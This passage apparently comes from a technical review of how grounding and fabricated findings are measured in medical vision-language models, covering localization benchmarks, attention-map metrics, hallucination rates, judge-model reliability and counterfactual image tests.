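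The new images also came from the same dataset as the training images, with the same kinds of scans and the same style of annotation. *LocAnyMed* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) shows how much this can matter. The team trained a small model on about 210,000 medical localization examples and measured F1 at IoU 0.5, which combines the share of the model's boxes that are right with the share of the expert's boxes that it finds. The model scored 85.59% on held-out images from the training datasets, but 33.63% on datasets it had never seen. GPT-5.5, with no extra training, scored 30.24% and 29.07% on the same tests, so the small model's lead fell from 55 points to less than five.

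Removing shared images would not have revealed this drop, because the held-out images were already separate from the training images. A claim that a model can find the evidence in ordinary practice needs to be tested on data from another source.

### Newer models and unfamiliar datasets

*MEDSIGHT* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) reports such a test for a model that outlines regions instead of writing coordinates. MedSIGHT produces special codes in its text, and a decoder turns each code into a mask marking the region's pixels. The researchers then drew a box around each mask. Without training on either task, the model had a mean IoU of 14.0% on 100 brain MRI images from S-Chain and 16.2% on 100 images from MedTrinity-25M. The best of the four other models, MedPLIB, scored 13.0% and 10.9%. With only 100 images, the one-point lead on S-Chain could easily be due to chance.

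MedSIGHT did far better on its developers' own benchmark, where its masks had a mean Dice score of 69.9%. For a single region, that would correspond to an IoU of about 0.54. The tests differ in several ways, including the datasets and the kind of output. Drawing a box around a mask can also magnify errors, since a few stray pixels far from the lesion hardly change the Dice score but can make the box much larger.

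The strongest general-purpose models have improved quickly. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 28, 2026) reports results for six of them on localization in two-dimensional medical images, apparently chest X-rays from the MS-CXR dataset. The measure was mean average precision at IoU 0.5, which rewards a model for finding the targets without adding false boxes. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.5 and Qwen 3.8-Max 58.2, well ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 (37.8), Claude Fable 5 (35.9), Gemini 3.1 Pro (35.0) and Kimi K3 (20.8). RadVLM, a model built for chest X-rays, scored 81.8.

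*Sage-Med* (November 2026) shows an even wider spread on MedSG-Bench, which tests localization with boxes in medical images. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 64.25%, while the average across 68 models was 5.56% and none of the 22 medical models in the comparison scored above 5.65%. Sage-Med-Preview, the paper's own medical model, performed about as well as GPT-6.2 Sol. With so many models near zero, mismatched coordinate formats may explain part of the gap.

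These scores use different measures and images, so they can't be compared with the 0.24 that GPT-5.5 reached on SLAKE to calculate a rate of progress. They do show that not every current model localizes as badly as those in Chen and colleagues' table, and that recent or medical models can still place boxes poorly.

A correctly placed box doesn't guarantee an accurate description. Rasheed and colleagues found that models could often locate cell nuclei on microscope slides but struggled to identify their type. On their microscopy and pathology tests, the best model scored 23.8, compared with 82.0 for humans.

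### Attention maps as a substitute for boxes

Many models can't draw boxes, so some researchers examine attention weights instead. These numbers set how much information from each image patch goes into the next step of the model's calculation. Plotted over the image, they form a heatmap that seems to show which parts of the image the model is using.

*How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a dataset called VGMED to compare these maps with expert annotations. It contains about 28,000 combinations of an image, a box and a question, from more than 40 public datasets. GPT-4 helped write the questions, and clinicians reviewed them to make sure answering required looking at the boxed region but little medical knowledge. Some are about whether an organ or lesion is present, and others are about features such as its size or shape.

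Their first measure, the attention ratio, compares the share of attention inside the box with the share of the image that the box covers. If *A<sub>i</sub>* is the attention on patch *i*, *M<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for patches inside the box and 0 elsewhere, and *n* is the number of patches, then

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\sum_i A_i M_i \,/\, \sum_i A_i}{\sum_i M_i \,/\, n}$$

A box that covers 5% of the image and receives 20% of the attention has a ratio of 4. A ratio of 1 means the box's share of the attention equals its share of the image.

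This ratio ignores how the attention spreads within the box. A model could concentrate on one corner of a lesion and get the same score as one that covers all of it. Liu and colleagues therefore added the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the attention map is from an even spread over the box. They first scale both maps so that each adds up to 1, which gives $\hat{A}$ and $\hat{M}$:

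$$D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{M} \,\|\, \hat{A}) = \sum_i \hat{M}_i \ln \frac{\hat{M}_i}{\hat{A}_i}$$

The KL divergence becomes infinite if any patch in the box gets no attention at all. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing each map with their average, $\hat{R} = (\hat{M} + \hat{A})/2$:

$$D_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{M} \,\|\, \hat{R}) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{A} \,\|\, \hat{R})$$

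Lower is better for both. The invented example below has an image of only four patches, with a box over the first two.

| Attention on the four patches | Attention ratio | KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

Both models put 80% of their attention inside the box, so the ratio is the same for both. The first scores better on the divergences because it spreads its attention evenly over the box.

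Liu and colleagues tested eight medical models, and by all three measures attention matched the expert's box less well on medical images than on everyday photographs. LLaVA-v1.5, a general-purpose model, showed the same weakness, so the problem seems to lie in reading medical images rather than in these particular models. However, the attention ratio depends on the size of the box. It can't exceed 2 for a box that covers half the image, and it can reach 100 for one that covers 1%. A fair comparison therefore needs boxes of similar size, but the group drew its photographs at random.

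The group also tried to improve the models' attention with VGRefine, a method that needs no extra training. It averages the model's 20 attention maps that best match expert boxes on everyday photographs, and marks the half of the image patches with the least attention. It then blocks the question's access to those patches at one layer of the model. With HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, average accuracy on closed questions from four medical datasets rose from 65.3% to 68.4%. Most of the gain came from PathVQA (60.7% to 67.6%), while accuracy on SLAKE barely changed (76.5% to 76.9%).

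Liu and colleagues take the gains as further evidence that poor grounding was limiting the model's performance. The result does show that changing attention can change answers. But average accuracy was 68.2% whether the lowest 30% or the lowest 90% of the image was blocked, so the exact choice of region may not matter much. Blocking the same number of patches at random would test whether location matters at all.

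Even an attention map that matches the expert's box perfectly doesn't prove that the model used that region. An attention weight sets how much information a patch passes on in one layer, and later layers may not use that information. The patch may also carry information from elsewhere in the image, because the image encoder has already mixed the patches. And the model may have based its answer on the wording of the question. It could attend closely to a blunted costophrenic angle and answer "yes" only because most questions about effusions have that answer.

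Five clinicians compared heatmaps from before and after VGRefine on 20 cases and found the refined ones more reasonable and trustworthy 76% of the time. They were judging whether the model appeared to look in a sensible place, which doesn't show whether that region affected the answer. Testing that requires removing or altering the region and asking the question again.

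## Counting fabricated findings

A model can place its boxes correctly and still fabricate findings, so researchers have to count the fabrications directly. Many papers instead report answer accuracy, or how closely the model's text resembles a radiologist's. Both measures can improve while fabrications become more common.

### What accuracy and text similarity miss

*ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to describe the image, state the relevant medical knowledge, and explain how the two led to an answer. A judge model then compared each part with a reference. On VQA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 78.6% of the questions correctly, but 47.8% of its visual descriptions contained a hallucination. Since 21.4% of the answers were wrong, at least 26.4% of the questions had a correct answer alongside a hallucinated description. InternVL3.5-8B was less accurate (69.7%) but hallucinated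 in fewer of its descriptions (35.0%).

Training can also make a model more accurate while increasing its visual hallucinations. When the group trained Qwen3.5-9B on only the medical-knowledge part of the reasoning, its accuracy on PathVQA rose from 72.7% to 75.6%, but its visual hallucination rate rose from 34.7% to 44.8%.

Text similarity has a different weakness, which is that a false sentence can share more words with the reference text than a true one does. BLEU measures how many short runs of words in the model's text also appear in the reference. BERTScore compares vectors for the words, so it can give credit for synonyms. Suppose the reference is "There is no pleural effusion on the left side." The false sentence "There is a pleural effusion on the left side" shares eight of its nine words with the reference, while the true sentence "The left pleural space contains no fluid" shares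 only four of its seven.

BERTScore handles rewording better, but it barely drops when a report contains errors. In *CTest-Metric* (2026), it fell by only about 0.02 after researchers inserted multiple errors into CT reports, while GREEN, a metric that looks for clinically significant errors in six categories, fell by 0.61. *ReEvalMed* (2025) similarly found that BERTScore tolerated harmless changes but penalized serious errors too little, while BLEU penalized harmless changes in style. For GPT-5's reports on a set of spine MRI scans, *Beyond Fluency* (Palau, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) found a BERTScore of 91.1 out of 100 but a BLEU of 0.5, and neither score measures how many findings the model made up.

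BLEU and BERTScore may still help to rank two versions of a model on the same images. *RadEval* (2025) found no significant relationship between either score and the number of significant errors when it pooled reports on different patients, but both were among the three best metrics when it compared reports on the same patient's images. But the error total includes omissions as well as fabrications, so a better score could mean only that the model missed fewer findings. This also applies to the text scores in the S-Chain study.

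### Asking about findings that are not there

A simple way to count fabrications is to ask about findings that are absent. The fabrication rate is

$$\text{Fabrication rate} = \frac{\text{“yes” answers about absent findings}}{\text{questions about absent findings}}$$

A model that always answers "no" gets a perfect 0%, so the test also needs questions about findings that are present. Balanced accuracy averages the share of present findings the model confirms and the share of absent findings it rejects. The hypothetical models below each answer 100 questions of each kind.

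| Model | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | Fabrication rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "no" | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Always says "yes" | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| Uses the image | 80 | 20 | 20% | 80% |

Real models come close to the first two rows. In Wang and Li's chest X-ray study, Qwen2-VL correctly rejected 88.8% of absent findings but confirmed only 20.8% of present ones, for a balanced accuracy of 54.8%. Gemini 3 Flash mostly answered "yes" and had a balanced accuracy of 52.7%, yet it had the lowest hallucination rate of the six models on these questions (20.8%). This is because only 21% of the questions were about absent findings, so a model that always answered "yes" would be wrong about 21% of the time. GPT-5.1 had a higher hallucination rate (29.8%) but was much better at telling present from absent findings, with a balanced accuracy of 74.2%.

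### Wrong images and false premises

A model may reject an absent finding in a plain yes-or-no question but accept it when the question assumes it is present. In *MedVH*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with six tasks built mostly around chest X-rays. They compared eight models, but Med-Flamingo was tested only on report writing because it couldn't handle multiple-choice questions without examples.

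In one task, the questions were about abnormalities that were absent from the image. Another replaced the image with an unrelated one, such as a picture of a retina, and let the model answer that the question didn't suit the image. In a third, the correct choice was "None of the above". In a fourth, the questions were about a feature that the image did not show, and one option pointed out the mistake. The score for each task is the share of questions that the model answered correctly.

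| Model | Absent abnormality | Wrong image | None of the above | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (general) | 32.4% | 97.8% | 24.4% | 35.6% |
| LLaVA (general) | 4.4% | 1.4% | 47.8% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 17.0% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| LLM-CXR (chest X-ray) | 34.8% | 10.4% | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| CheXagent (chest X-ray) | 37.8% | 15.4% | 25.8% | 18.2% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that medical models hallucinate more than general ones. Their results support this when the medical models are compared with GPT-4V on wrong images and false premises, but not for general models as a group. LLaVA, a general model, did worse than all three medical models in the table on wrong images, and CheXagent, a medical model, did best on absent abnormalities. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) offers some newer support. It tested ten models on 1,000 image-question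 pairs, and the specialized models did worse than general ones of the same size.

A model can also raise its score on these tests by favoring one answer. LLaVA scored 47.8% because it tended to choose "None of the above" whatever the question. When the researchers used that phrase as the escape option in the wrong-image and false-premise tasks, LLaVA's scores rose there too, while GPT-4V's fell.

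To guard against this, the group combined resistance to the trap, *h*, with accuracy on ordinary versions of the questions, *b*. With equal weights, their characterization score is

$$C = \frac{2hb}{h+b}$$

On wrong images, GPT-4V had *h* = 0.978 and *b* = 0.244, which gives 0.39. CheXagent had 0.154 and 0.410, which gives 0.22. The formula gives a low score to a model that does badly on either part, but it doesn't remove the effect of a habit. LLaVA still had the highest score on the "None of the above" task, with 0.35 against 0.33 for CheXagent.

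In the fifth task, the model had to justify or reject a suggested answer. CheXagent rejected 96.4% of wrong suggestions, but it also rejected 76.8% of correct ones. After rejecting a wrong suggestion, it gave the right answer in only 9.4% of cases. A test of this kind has to include correct suggestions, because otherwise a model can score well by rejecting everything.

None of these models had to box its evidence, so MedVH provides tests for grounded reasoning but no evidence for or against it.

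### Checking one claim at a time

Longer outputs need a different count. A clinician or a judge model splits the text into single claims about the image and marks each one as supported or not:

$$\text{Fabricated share} = \frac{\text{unsupported claims about the image}}{\text{all claims about the image}}$$

In the earlier chest X-ray example, the text-only reasoning included two observations before its answer: a blunted left costophrenic angle and an enlarged heart. The second was false, so the fabricated share is 50%. The statement that an effusion blunts the angle doesn't count because it is general medical knowledge.

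For the sixth MedVH task, report writing, Gu and colleagues used a version of this measure called CHAIR, the share of reported diseases that were falsely reported. On 200 chest X-rays, CheXagent had the lowest score (46.1%), compared with 66.5% for GPT-4V.

The hypothetical outputs below show two ways the share can mislead. Each model describes 100 images that contain 200 real abnormalities in total.

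| Output style | Claims | Fabricated | Fabricated share | Fabrications per image | Real abnormalities missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 250 | 100 | 40% | 1.00 | 25% |
| Brief | 80 | 16 | 20% | 0.16 | 68% |
| Detailed, plus 400 true remarks about normal anatomy | 650 | 100 | 15% | 1.00 | 25% |

The brief model fabricates less mainly because it reports less. The padded model has the lowest fabricated share but invents as many findings as the detailed one. Padding matters for grounded reasoning because a model that has to box every step may add easy steps about healthy structures, such as "the right angle is sharp". Reporting all three numbers would reveal both underreporting and padding.

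Wang and Li combined six models and, at the extreme, accepted a finding only if all six reported it. The fabrication rate fell to zero, but the combination missed 85.1% of the real findings. Their link between length and hallucination partly held among responses to the same kind of prompt. When the prompt asked for possible diagnoses, a hallucinated output was longer than a clean one in about 79% of random pairs. Length didn't help identify hallucinations in answers to yes-or-no questions, where the figure was 45%.

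Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, applied claim-by-claim checking to chains of thought. Their work uses general-image benchmarks, not medical ones. A judge model first describes the image, then splits the reasoning into steps and labels each as perception or reasoning. It marks only the perception steps as faithful or unfaithful to the image. The unfaithful perception rate (UPR) is

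$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{unfaithful perception steps}}{\text{all perception steps}}$$

A chain with six steps, of which four describe the image and one of those is false, has a UPR of 25%. "Faithful" here means true to the image, not that the step influenced the answer. (The hallucinated visual reasoning rate in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is different again, since it counts visual claims attached to answers that don't change with the image.)

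The group also tried to lower the UPR by having models rewrite any step that Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged as unfaithful. On MMVP, a test of visual perception, this cut OpenVLThinker's UPR from 11.8% to 2.3%, but its accuracy fell from 50.7% to 47.7%. ThinkLite-VL's UPR fell from 8.4% to 1.7%, and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. The true reductions in UPR could be smaller, because Claude 4 Sonnet did the scoring, and two closely related models may miss the same errors.

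### When the judge is wrong

The accuracy of claim-by-claim counts depends on the judge. Uppaal and colleagues compared several judge models with two human annotators on 300 examples, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 0.93 for counting perception steps but 0.69 for counting unfaithful ones. The researchers also tried giving the judge boxes from an object detector, but the boxes were too inaccurate to help.

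Summary scores can make a judge look much better than it is. Wang and Li checked their judge against human labels on 210 outputs:

| | Humans found a hallucination | Humans found none |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge found a hallucination** | 171 | 34 |
| **Judge found none** | 1 | 4 |

Wang and Li report an F1 of 0.907 for the judge, based on its precision (the share of flagged outputs that contain a hallucination) and its recall (the share of hallucinated outputs that it flags). A judge that flagged every output would have an F1 of 0.901, and this one flagged 34 of the 38 clean outputs. They attribute the judge's low Cohen's kappa (0.150), which measures agreement with the human labels, to the small number of clean outputs. That is part of the explanation, but a judge with this error rate could hardly detect an improvement if grounded reasoning produced more clean outputs. Their main hallucination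 rates come instead from a keyword-based program, which agreed with the human labels much better (kappa 0.870).

A plausible explanation can also lead a judge to accept a false claim. *Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le et al., 2026) asked models whether statements about PET/CT scans, which overlay a map of metabolic activity on a CT scan, were true. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88% of the false statements when they appeared alone, but only 70% when they came with a plausible rationale written by a clinician. Rationales written by a language model did not have this effect on Gemini. It seems safer to show a judge each claim without the reasoning around it.

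Even without a misleading explanation, the models in that study were weak judges of finer details. Half of the benchmark's statements about lesion features and diagnoses are false, so calling all of them false would give an F1 of 0.67. GPT-4o scored 0.69 on features and 0.71 on diagnoses. Newer models may do better, but anyone who uses one as a judge should check it on the kind of scan being studied, with plenty of clean outputs in the sample.

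The reference descriptions can be wrong too. The judge in Yang and colleagues' ClinHallu agreed with evaluators who had medical backgrounds on 91.7% of the visual-hallucination labels, almost as often as the evaluators agreed with each other (93.2%). But a language model wrote the reference descriptions, and the filter checked only that they were complete and consistent with the correct answer, so a false observation that supported the right answer could pass.

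In the study, training Qwen3.5-9B on full reasoning text lowered its visual hallucinations on VQA-RAD from 32.3% to 22.6%, compared with 28.2% after training on answers alone. One model wrote both the training text and the references, so some of the gain may come from learning to describe images the way that model does. If the gain is real, it came without bounding boxes, which is another reason to include a text-only version in the comparison.

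Researchers also need to judge each boxed reasoning step to see whether false statements tend to come with misplaced boxes. Existing report metrics don't quite allow this. According to *RadMatch* (2026), GREEN doesn't link the errors it finds to particular sentences, RadFact doesn't record the type of error, and CRIMSON covers only abnormal findings.

### HEAL-MedVQA and Localize-before-Answer

*Localizing Before Answering* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) comes closest of these studies to testing the claim directly. It introduces HEAL-MedVQA, a dataset built to measure hallucination in models that locate a region before answering. The dataset has about 67,000 question-answer pairs on 34,000 chest X-rays from the public MIMIC-CXR and VinDr-CXR collections. Closed questions, such as "Does the right lower lung have pneumonia?", account for 45,331 of the pairs, and the other 22,573 are open.

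Its regions are masks rather than boxes, and they cover eight anatomical areas, including the heart and parts of the lungs. Three radiologists drew the masks for the test set, and a segmentation model produced those for training. The team generated the questions automatically, treating a disease as present in an area if more than half of the disease's box lay inside the area's mask. VinDr-CXR came with disease boxes. A detection model produced the boxes for MIMIC-CXR, and the team used the written reports to remove diseases that were absent.

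The benchmark has two tests for shortcuts, both of which start from questions that the model correctly answered "yes":

- **Textual Perturbation Test (TPT):** change the disease or the area named in the question, and measure how often the answer changes to "no".
- **Visual Perturbation Test (VPT):** paste in the same area from a patient without the disease, and measure how often the answer changes to "no".

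If a model correctly says "yes" to 200 questions and changes 150 of those answers to "no", it scores 75%. Both tests favor a model that switches to "no" too easily. In the textual test, the new disease might also be present, and "yes" would still be correct. In the visual test, the model might react to the visible edge of the pasted patch. Pasting in an area with the same disease would check for this, because the answer should then stay "yes", but the paper doesn't report such a control.

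The team's own model, Localize-before-Answer (LobA), starts from LLaVA-Med. It learns to begin each answer with the location of the area in question, as a special token that a separate decoder turns into a mask. LobA then uses its own mask to change how it reads the image, which the team calls self-prompting. It doubles the weight on patches inside the mask, so an area that would have received 20% of the attention gets about 33%. Finally, it compares the probability of each possible next word before and after this highlighting:

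$$p \propto \frac{p_{\text{after}}^{\,1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{before}}^{\,\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

This exaggerates whatever the highlighting changed. If the only options are "yes" and "no", and highlighting raises "no" from 50% to 60%, the formula raises it further to about 63%.

The team compared LobA with LLaVA-Med trained on the same dataset, and with LISA, another model that produces masks. They also added three existing methods to LLaVA-Med. Prompt Highlighter increases attention to a chosen region, VCD contrasts the model's predictions with those for a distorted image, and CRG guides the model toward a region without further training. These are the F1 scores in *Localizing Before Answering*:

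| Model | MIMIC, yes/no | MIMIC, open | VinDr, yes/no | VinDr, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not trained on the dataset | 0.646 | 0.109 | 0.599 | 0.097 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.722 | 0.551 | 0.703 | 0.523 |
| LISA | 0.716 | 0.524 | 0.707 | 0.521 |
| LLaVA-Med + Prompt Highlighter | 0.735 | 0.563 | 0.716 | 0.522 |
| LLaVA-Med + VCD | 0.716 | 0.566 | 0.652 | 0.501 |
| LLaVA-Med + CRG | 0.731 | 0.544 | 0.689 | 0.509 |
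| LobA, localization only | 0.727 | 0.544 | 0.724 | 0.511 |
| LobA, full | 0.752 | 0.581 | 0.728 | 0.542 |

The full model had the highest F1 in every column, 0.019 to 0.030 above LLaVA-Med. (The paper's headline gain of 5.44% is the relative increase from 0.551 to 0.581.) But the version that only localized before answering, without self-prompting, is closer to a grounded reasoning step. It did better than LLaVA-Med on yes-or-no questions and worse on open ones.

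F1 mixes fabrications with missed findings. Subtracting the paper's precision scores from 1 gives the share of reported diseases that were false:

| Model | MIMIC, yes/no | MIMIC, open | VinDr, yes/no | VinDr, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 28.8% | 45.9% | 29.2% | 48.1% |
| LobA, localization only | 28.4% | 44.3% | 25.5% | 47.4% |
| LobA, full | 24.1% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 46.7% |

Localization alone slightly reduced the share of false findings in every column, but on open questions the model also missed more diseases. It found 53.5% of them in MIMIC, down from 56.5%, and 50.7% in VinDr, down from 53.0%. That looks more like reporting fewer findings than identifying diseases more accurately. The full model reduced false reports without missing more diseases.

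On the shortcut tests, LobA changed its answer slightly more often than LLaVA-Med. Its VPT score was 73.4% on MIMIC and 70.1% on VinDr, compared with LLaVA-Med's 69.6% and 68.0%. Its TPT scores were 1.4 to 3.9 points higher, although Prompt Highlighter scored higher than LobA when the question named a different disease on VinDr. In the team's comparison of LobA's components, localization alone barely changed the average VPT score (73.8%, against 74.3% for LLaVA-Med).

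There are reasons to doubt differences this small. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and LLaVA-Med's F1 on MIMIC yes-or-no questions (0.722) is higher than both its precision (0.712) and its recall (0.709), which is impossible if the F1 comes from those two numbers. In an appendix that tests different strengths of highlighting, self-prompting does nothing at a strength of 1, so the score should match the localization-only version. On VinDr yes-or-no questions it was 0.698 instead of 0.724, a gap as large as the full model's gain over LLaVA-Med there.

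Taken at face value, HEAL-MedVQA shows that locating an area and then forcing the model to attend to it modestly reduced false disease reports on chest X-rays, but not that writing a location is enough. LobA marks the area named in the question, such as the right lower lung, rather than the abnormality itself, and does so once per answer instead of at each reasoning step. The comparison has no text-only reasoning and no shuffled masks. Highlighting a random area of the same size would have been an especially useful control, because without it the gain could come from stronger attention to the image in general.

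## Testing whether the answer depends on the image and the marked region

A model that answers "yes" because it sees a blunted costophrenic angle should change its answer when the image no longer shows the blunting. Researchers test this by asking the same question about an altered version of the image, called a counterfactual image. This can range from a gray square to an X-ray with one small area repainted.

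| Alteration | In the pleural effusion example | What can mislead the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Replace the X-ray with a gray square | The model may refuse to answer, which counts as an error |
| Swapped image | Use another patient's X-ray | The other patient may have an effusion too |
| Masked region | Black out the left costophrenic angle | The model may react to the black patch itself |
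| Edited region | Repaint the angle so that it looks sharp | The edit may leave traces of the fluid |

### Blank and swapped images

*Beyond Accuracy* (March 2026) reports blank-image and swapped-image tests of three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One was the original model. The other two had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards outputs that pass a rule-based check, in this case for a correct answer. The text-trained version was trained on about 23,000 medical questions without images, and the image-trained version on image questions from PMC-VQA.

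Each version answered 100 questions from each of PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. It saw every question with the correct image, with a plain gray image, and with a random image from the same dataset. The researchers then calculated four measures:

- **Visual reliance score (VRS):** accuracy with the correct image minus accuracy with the swapped image.
- **Blank drop:** accuracy with the correct image minus accuracy with the gray image.
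- **Image sensitivity:** how often the answer changes when the image is swapped, whether or not either answer is correct.
- **Hallucinated visual reasoning rate (HVRR):** how often the reasoning makes a claim about the image but the answer stays the same after the swap.

With *a* for the answer, the last two are

$$\text{IS} = P(a_{\text{real}} \neq a_{\text{swapped}}), \qquad \text{HVRR} = P(\text{visual claim and } a_{\text{real}} = a_{\text{swapped}})$$

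A program looks for visual claims by their wording, such as "shows", "upper" or "irregular", and ignores phrases that repeat the question. These are the averages over the four datasets:

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy | VRS | Blank drop | Image sensitivity | HVRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 12.7 points | 13.0 points | 48.2% | 38% |
| Text-trained | 56.2% | 10.5 points | 11.5 points | 50.0% | 40% |
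| Image-trained | 58.8% | 10.0 points | 12.5 points | 39.8% | 43% |

The image-trained version was the most accurate and changed its answer least often. The paper concludes that this kind of training raises accuracy while weakening the model's use of the image.

That conclusion depends on which answers stopped changing. Swapping the image can turn a right answer wrong, turn a wrong answer right, or replace one wrong answer with another. The paper reports the first two rates, and the third follows by subtraction. Image sensitivity was 8.4 points lower in the image-trained version than in the original. About 3.6 of those points come from fewer right answers turning wrong, but 4.1 come from fewer changes from one wrong answer to another, which is hardly a sign of weaker grounding.

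On VQA-RAD, the image-trained version had a higher VRS than the original (17 points against 9) but a lower image sensitivity (29% against 43%). The paper suggests that better text shortcuts could raise VRS, but a pure text shortcut gives the same answer with either image and so adds nothing to it. A simpler explanation is that the image-trained version changed its answer less often mainly because the correct image misled it less often. If every question had two possible answers, swapping the image must have turned the original model's answer from right to wrong on 26% of questions and from wrong to right on 17%. For the image-trained version, the figures would be 23% and 6%.

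With 100 questions per dataset, many of the differences could also be due to chance. For example, the text-trained version scored higher on PathVQA with swapped images (65%) than with the correct ones (56%). But the 95% confidence interval for its VRS runs from −21 to 5 points, so the paper doesn't establish that the correct images lowered its score.

PathVQA also shows why testing with a blank image isn't enough. The original model's accuracy was 62% with either the correct image or a random pathology image, but fell to 48% with a gray one. The gray-image result alone would suggest that the model was using the correct image. Accuracy may have fallen because a gray image gives no clue to the kind of picture the question is about, or because it is so unusual that it disrupts the model.

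Some image swaps are easy to notice. When asked "Is the liver normal?" about an abdominal CT scan, both trained versions answered yes. When a chest X-ray replaced the scan, both wrote that chest X-rays are poorly suited to judging the liver. The image-trained version then gave no definite answer, but the text-trained version still described the liver as normal in size and shape.

Replacing the image with another scan of the same type makes the test stricter. *MedLVR* (Xi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 10,000 training questions written by a language model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 60.3% correctly with the right image, 33.7% with another image of the same type, and 28.4% with no image. The 26.6-point drop between the first two conditions suggests that many of its correct answers depended on the particular image. This check is worth running on any question set before using it to test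 grounding.

### When an unchanged answer is correct

HVRR has a flaw that makes its values hard to interpret: two different images often have the same correct answer. The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose that the correct answer to a set of yes-or-no questions is "no" 70% of the time, both for the original images and for the swapped ones. A model that reads every image perfectly will still give the same answer to both with probability

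$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

If every answer from this model also mentions something it sees, its HVRR is 58%, worse than that of any of the three versions in the table. Its image sensitivity is 42%, close to the image-trained version's 39.8%.

The paper also reports that, among responses that made a visual claim, the answer stayed the same 54.5% of the time for the original model, 53.4% for the text-trained version and 60.9% for the image-trained one. (The paper's pseudocode labels this rate HVRR, so anyone reusing the metric should check which version they have.) The paper treats a rate above 50% as a sign that visual claims are more often ungrounded than grounded, but in the example above, a perfect reader would also have a rate above 50%.

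The number of possible answers also affects these rates. With four equally common options, a perfect reader would repeat its answer only 25% of the time. The rates were 40.0–48.4% on PMC-VQA, which has four options per question, and 58.0–69.6% on VQA-RAD, where many questions are yes-or-no. The paper connects the low rates on PMC-VQA with stronger grounding, but a perfect reader would also repeat its answer less often on PMC-VQA than on VQA-RAD.

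Comparisons between the three versions are safer because all of them answered the same questions, but a model can still repeat itself more often just by favoring "no". HVRR also doesn't measure whether the visual claim is true. If a model correctly describes a normal heart in two patients and answers "no" both times, its reasoning is counted as hallucinated. The researchers describe a manual audit that would have sorted such claims, but they don't report its results.

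Choosing replacement images whose correct answer differs from the original's would fix most of this problem. A model that read every image correctly would then change its answer every time, and every repeated answer would be an error. The visual perturbation test in HEAL-MedVQA already works this way.

### Masking the region

Swapping the whole image for another shows whether the model uses the image, but not which part it uses. To test the marked region, researchers cover it and compare the result with covering an equally large area elsewhere. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell whether a drop in accuracy came from losing the marked region or from damaging the image in general.

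Xi and colleagues ran this test in April 2026 on 200 held-out cases with expert boxes. For each case they also chose five random regions with the same area as the box and no overlap with it. Their measure of how much the answer depends on the expert's region is

$$\Delta = (\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{box masked}}) - (\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random masked}}) = \text{Acc}_{\text{random masked}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{box masked}}$$

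Accuracy on the full image cancels out when the drop under a random mask is subtracted from the drop when the expert's region is masked. Suppose one model falls from 70% to 60% under a random mask and to 50% when the expert's region is masked, while another falls from 70% to 69% and 59% under the same masks. Both score 10 points, although the first is far more sensitive to damage of any kind. Reporting all three accuracies helps show this difference.

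MedLVR, the model they were testing, never writes a box. It is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that runs eight extra internal steps before answering, each of which produces a vector instead of a word. During training, the researchers pulled these vectors toward the average of the image patches inside the expert's box. The result therefore concerns training with boxes, not reasoning that cites them. They compared versions trained on the same images, questions and answers:

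| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B (April 2026) | Extra fall in accuracy when the expert's region is masked | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 4.7 points | 1.2 to 8.1 |
| With expert boxes, no internal steps | 6.3 points | 2.8 to 9.6 |
| With internal steps, no boxes | 5.9 points | 2.3 to 9.2 |
| With internal steps and expert boxes | 10.7 points | 6.7 to 14.8 |

All four versions depended more on the expert's region than on a random one, including the version that never trained on boxes. Adding boxes without the internal steps raised the figure by only 1.6 points, which is small compared with the width of the intervals. Combining boxes with the internal steps had a clearer effect, but its interval still overlaps the others. Because every version was tested on the same 200 cases, a paired test of the differences would have been more informative than four separate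 intervals.

The versions may also differ in training. In one place, the paper says the version with both components also had reinforcement learning on its answers, which could explain part of its larger fall. Random regions are an imperfect control too, because the researchers matched their area but not their content. A random rectangle over the black background of a scan hides nothing, which makes the expert's region look important by comparison. Masking another organ would be a stricter control.

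The paper's accuracy results do not clearly support its conclusion that boxes work better in combination with the internal steps. It reports that boxes raised average accuracy on five other benchmarks by 0.7 points without the steps and by 1.4 points with them. The 0.7-point gain assumes that the version trained only on questions and answers averaged 49.7%, but the paper's benchmark scores for that version average 48.9%. With the lower figure, boxes raised accuracy by 1.5 points without the steps, and the advantage of combining the two disappears.

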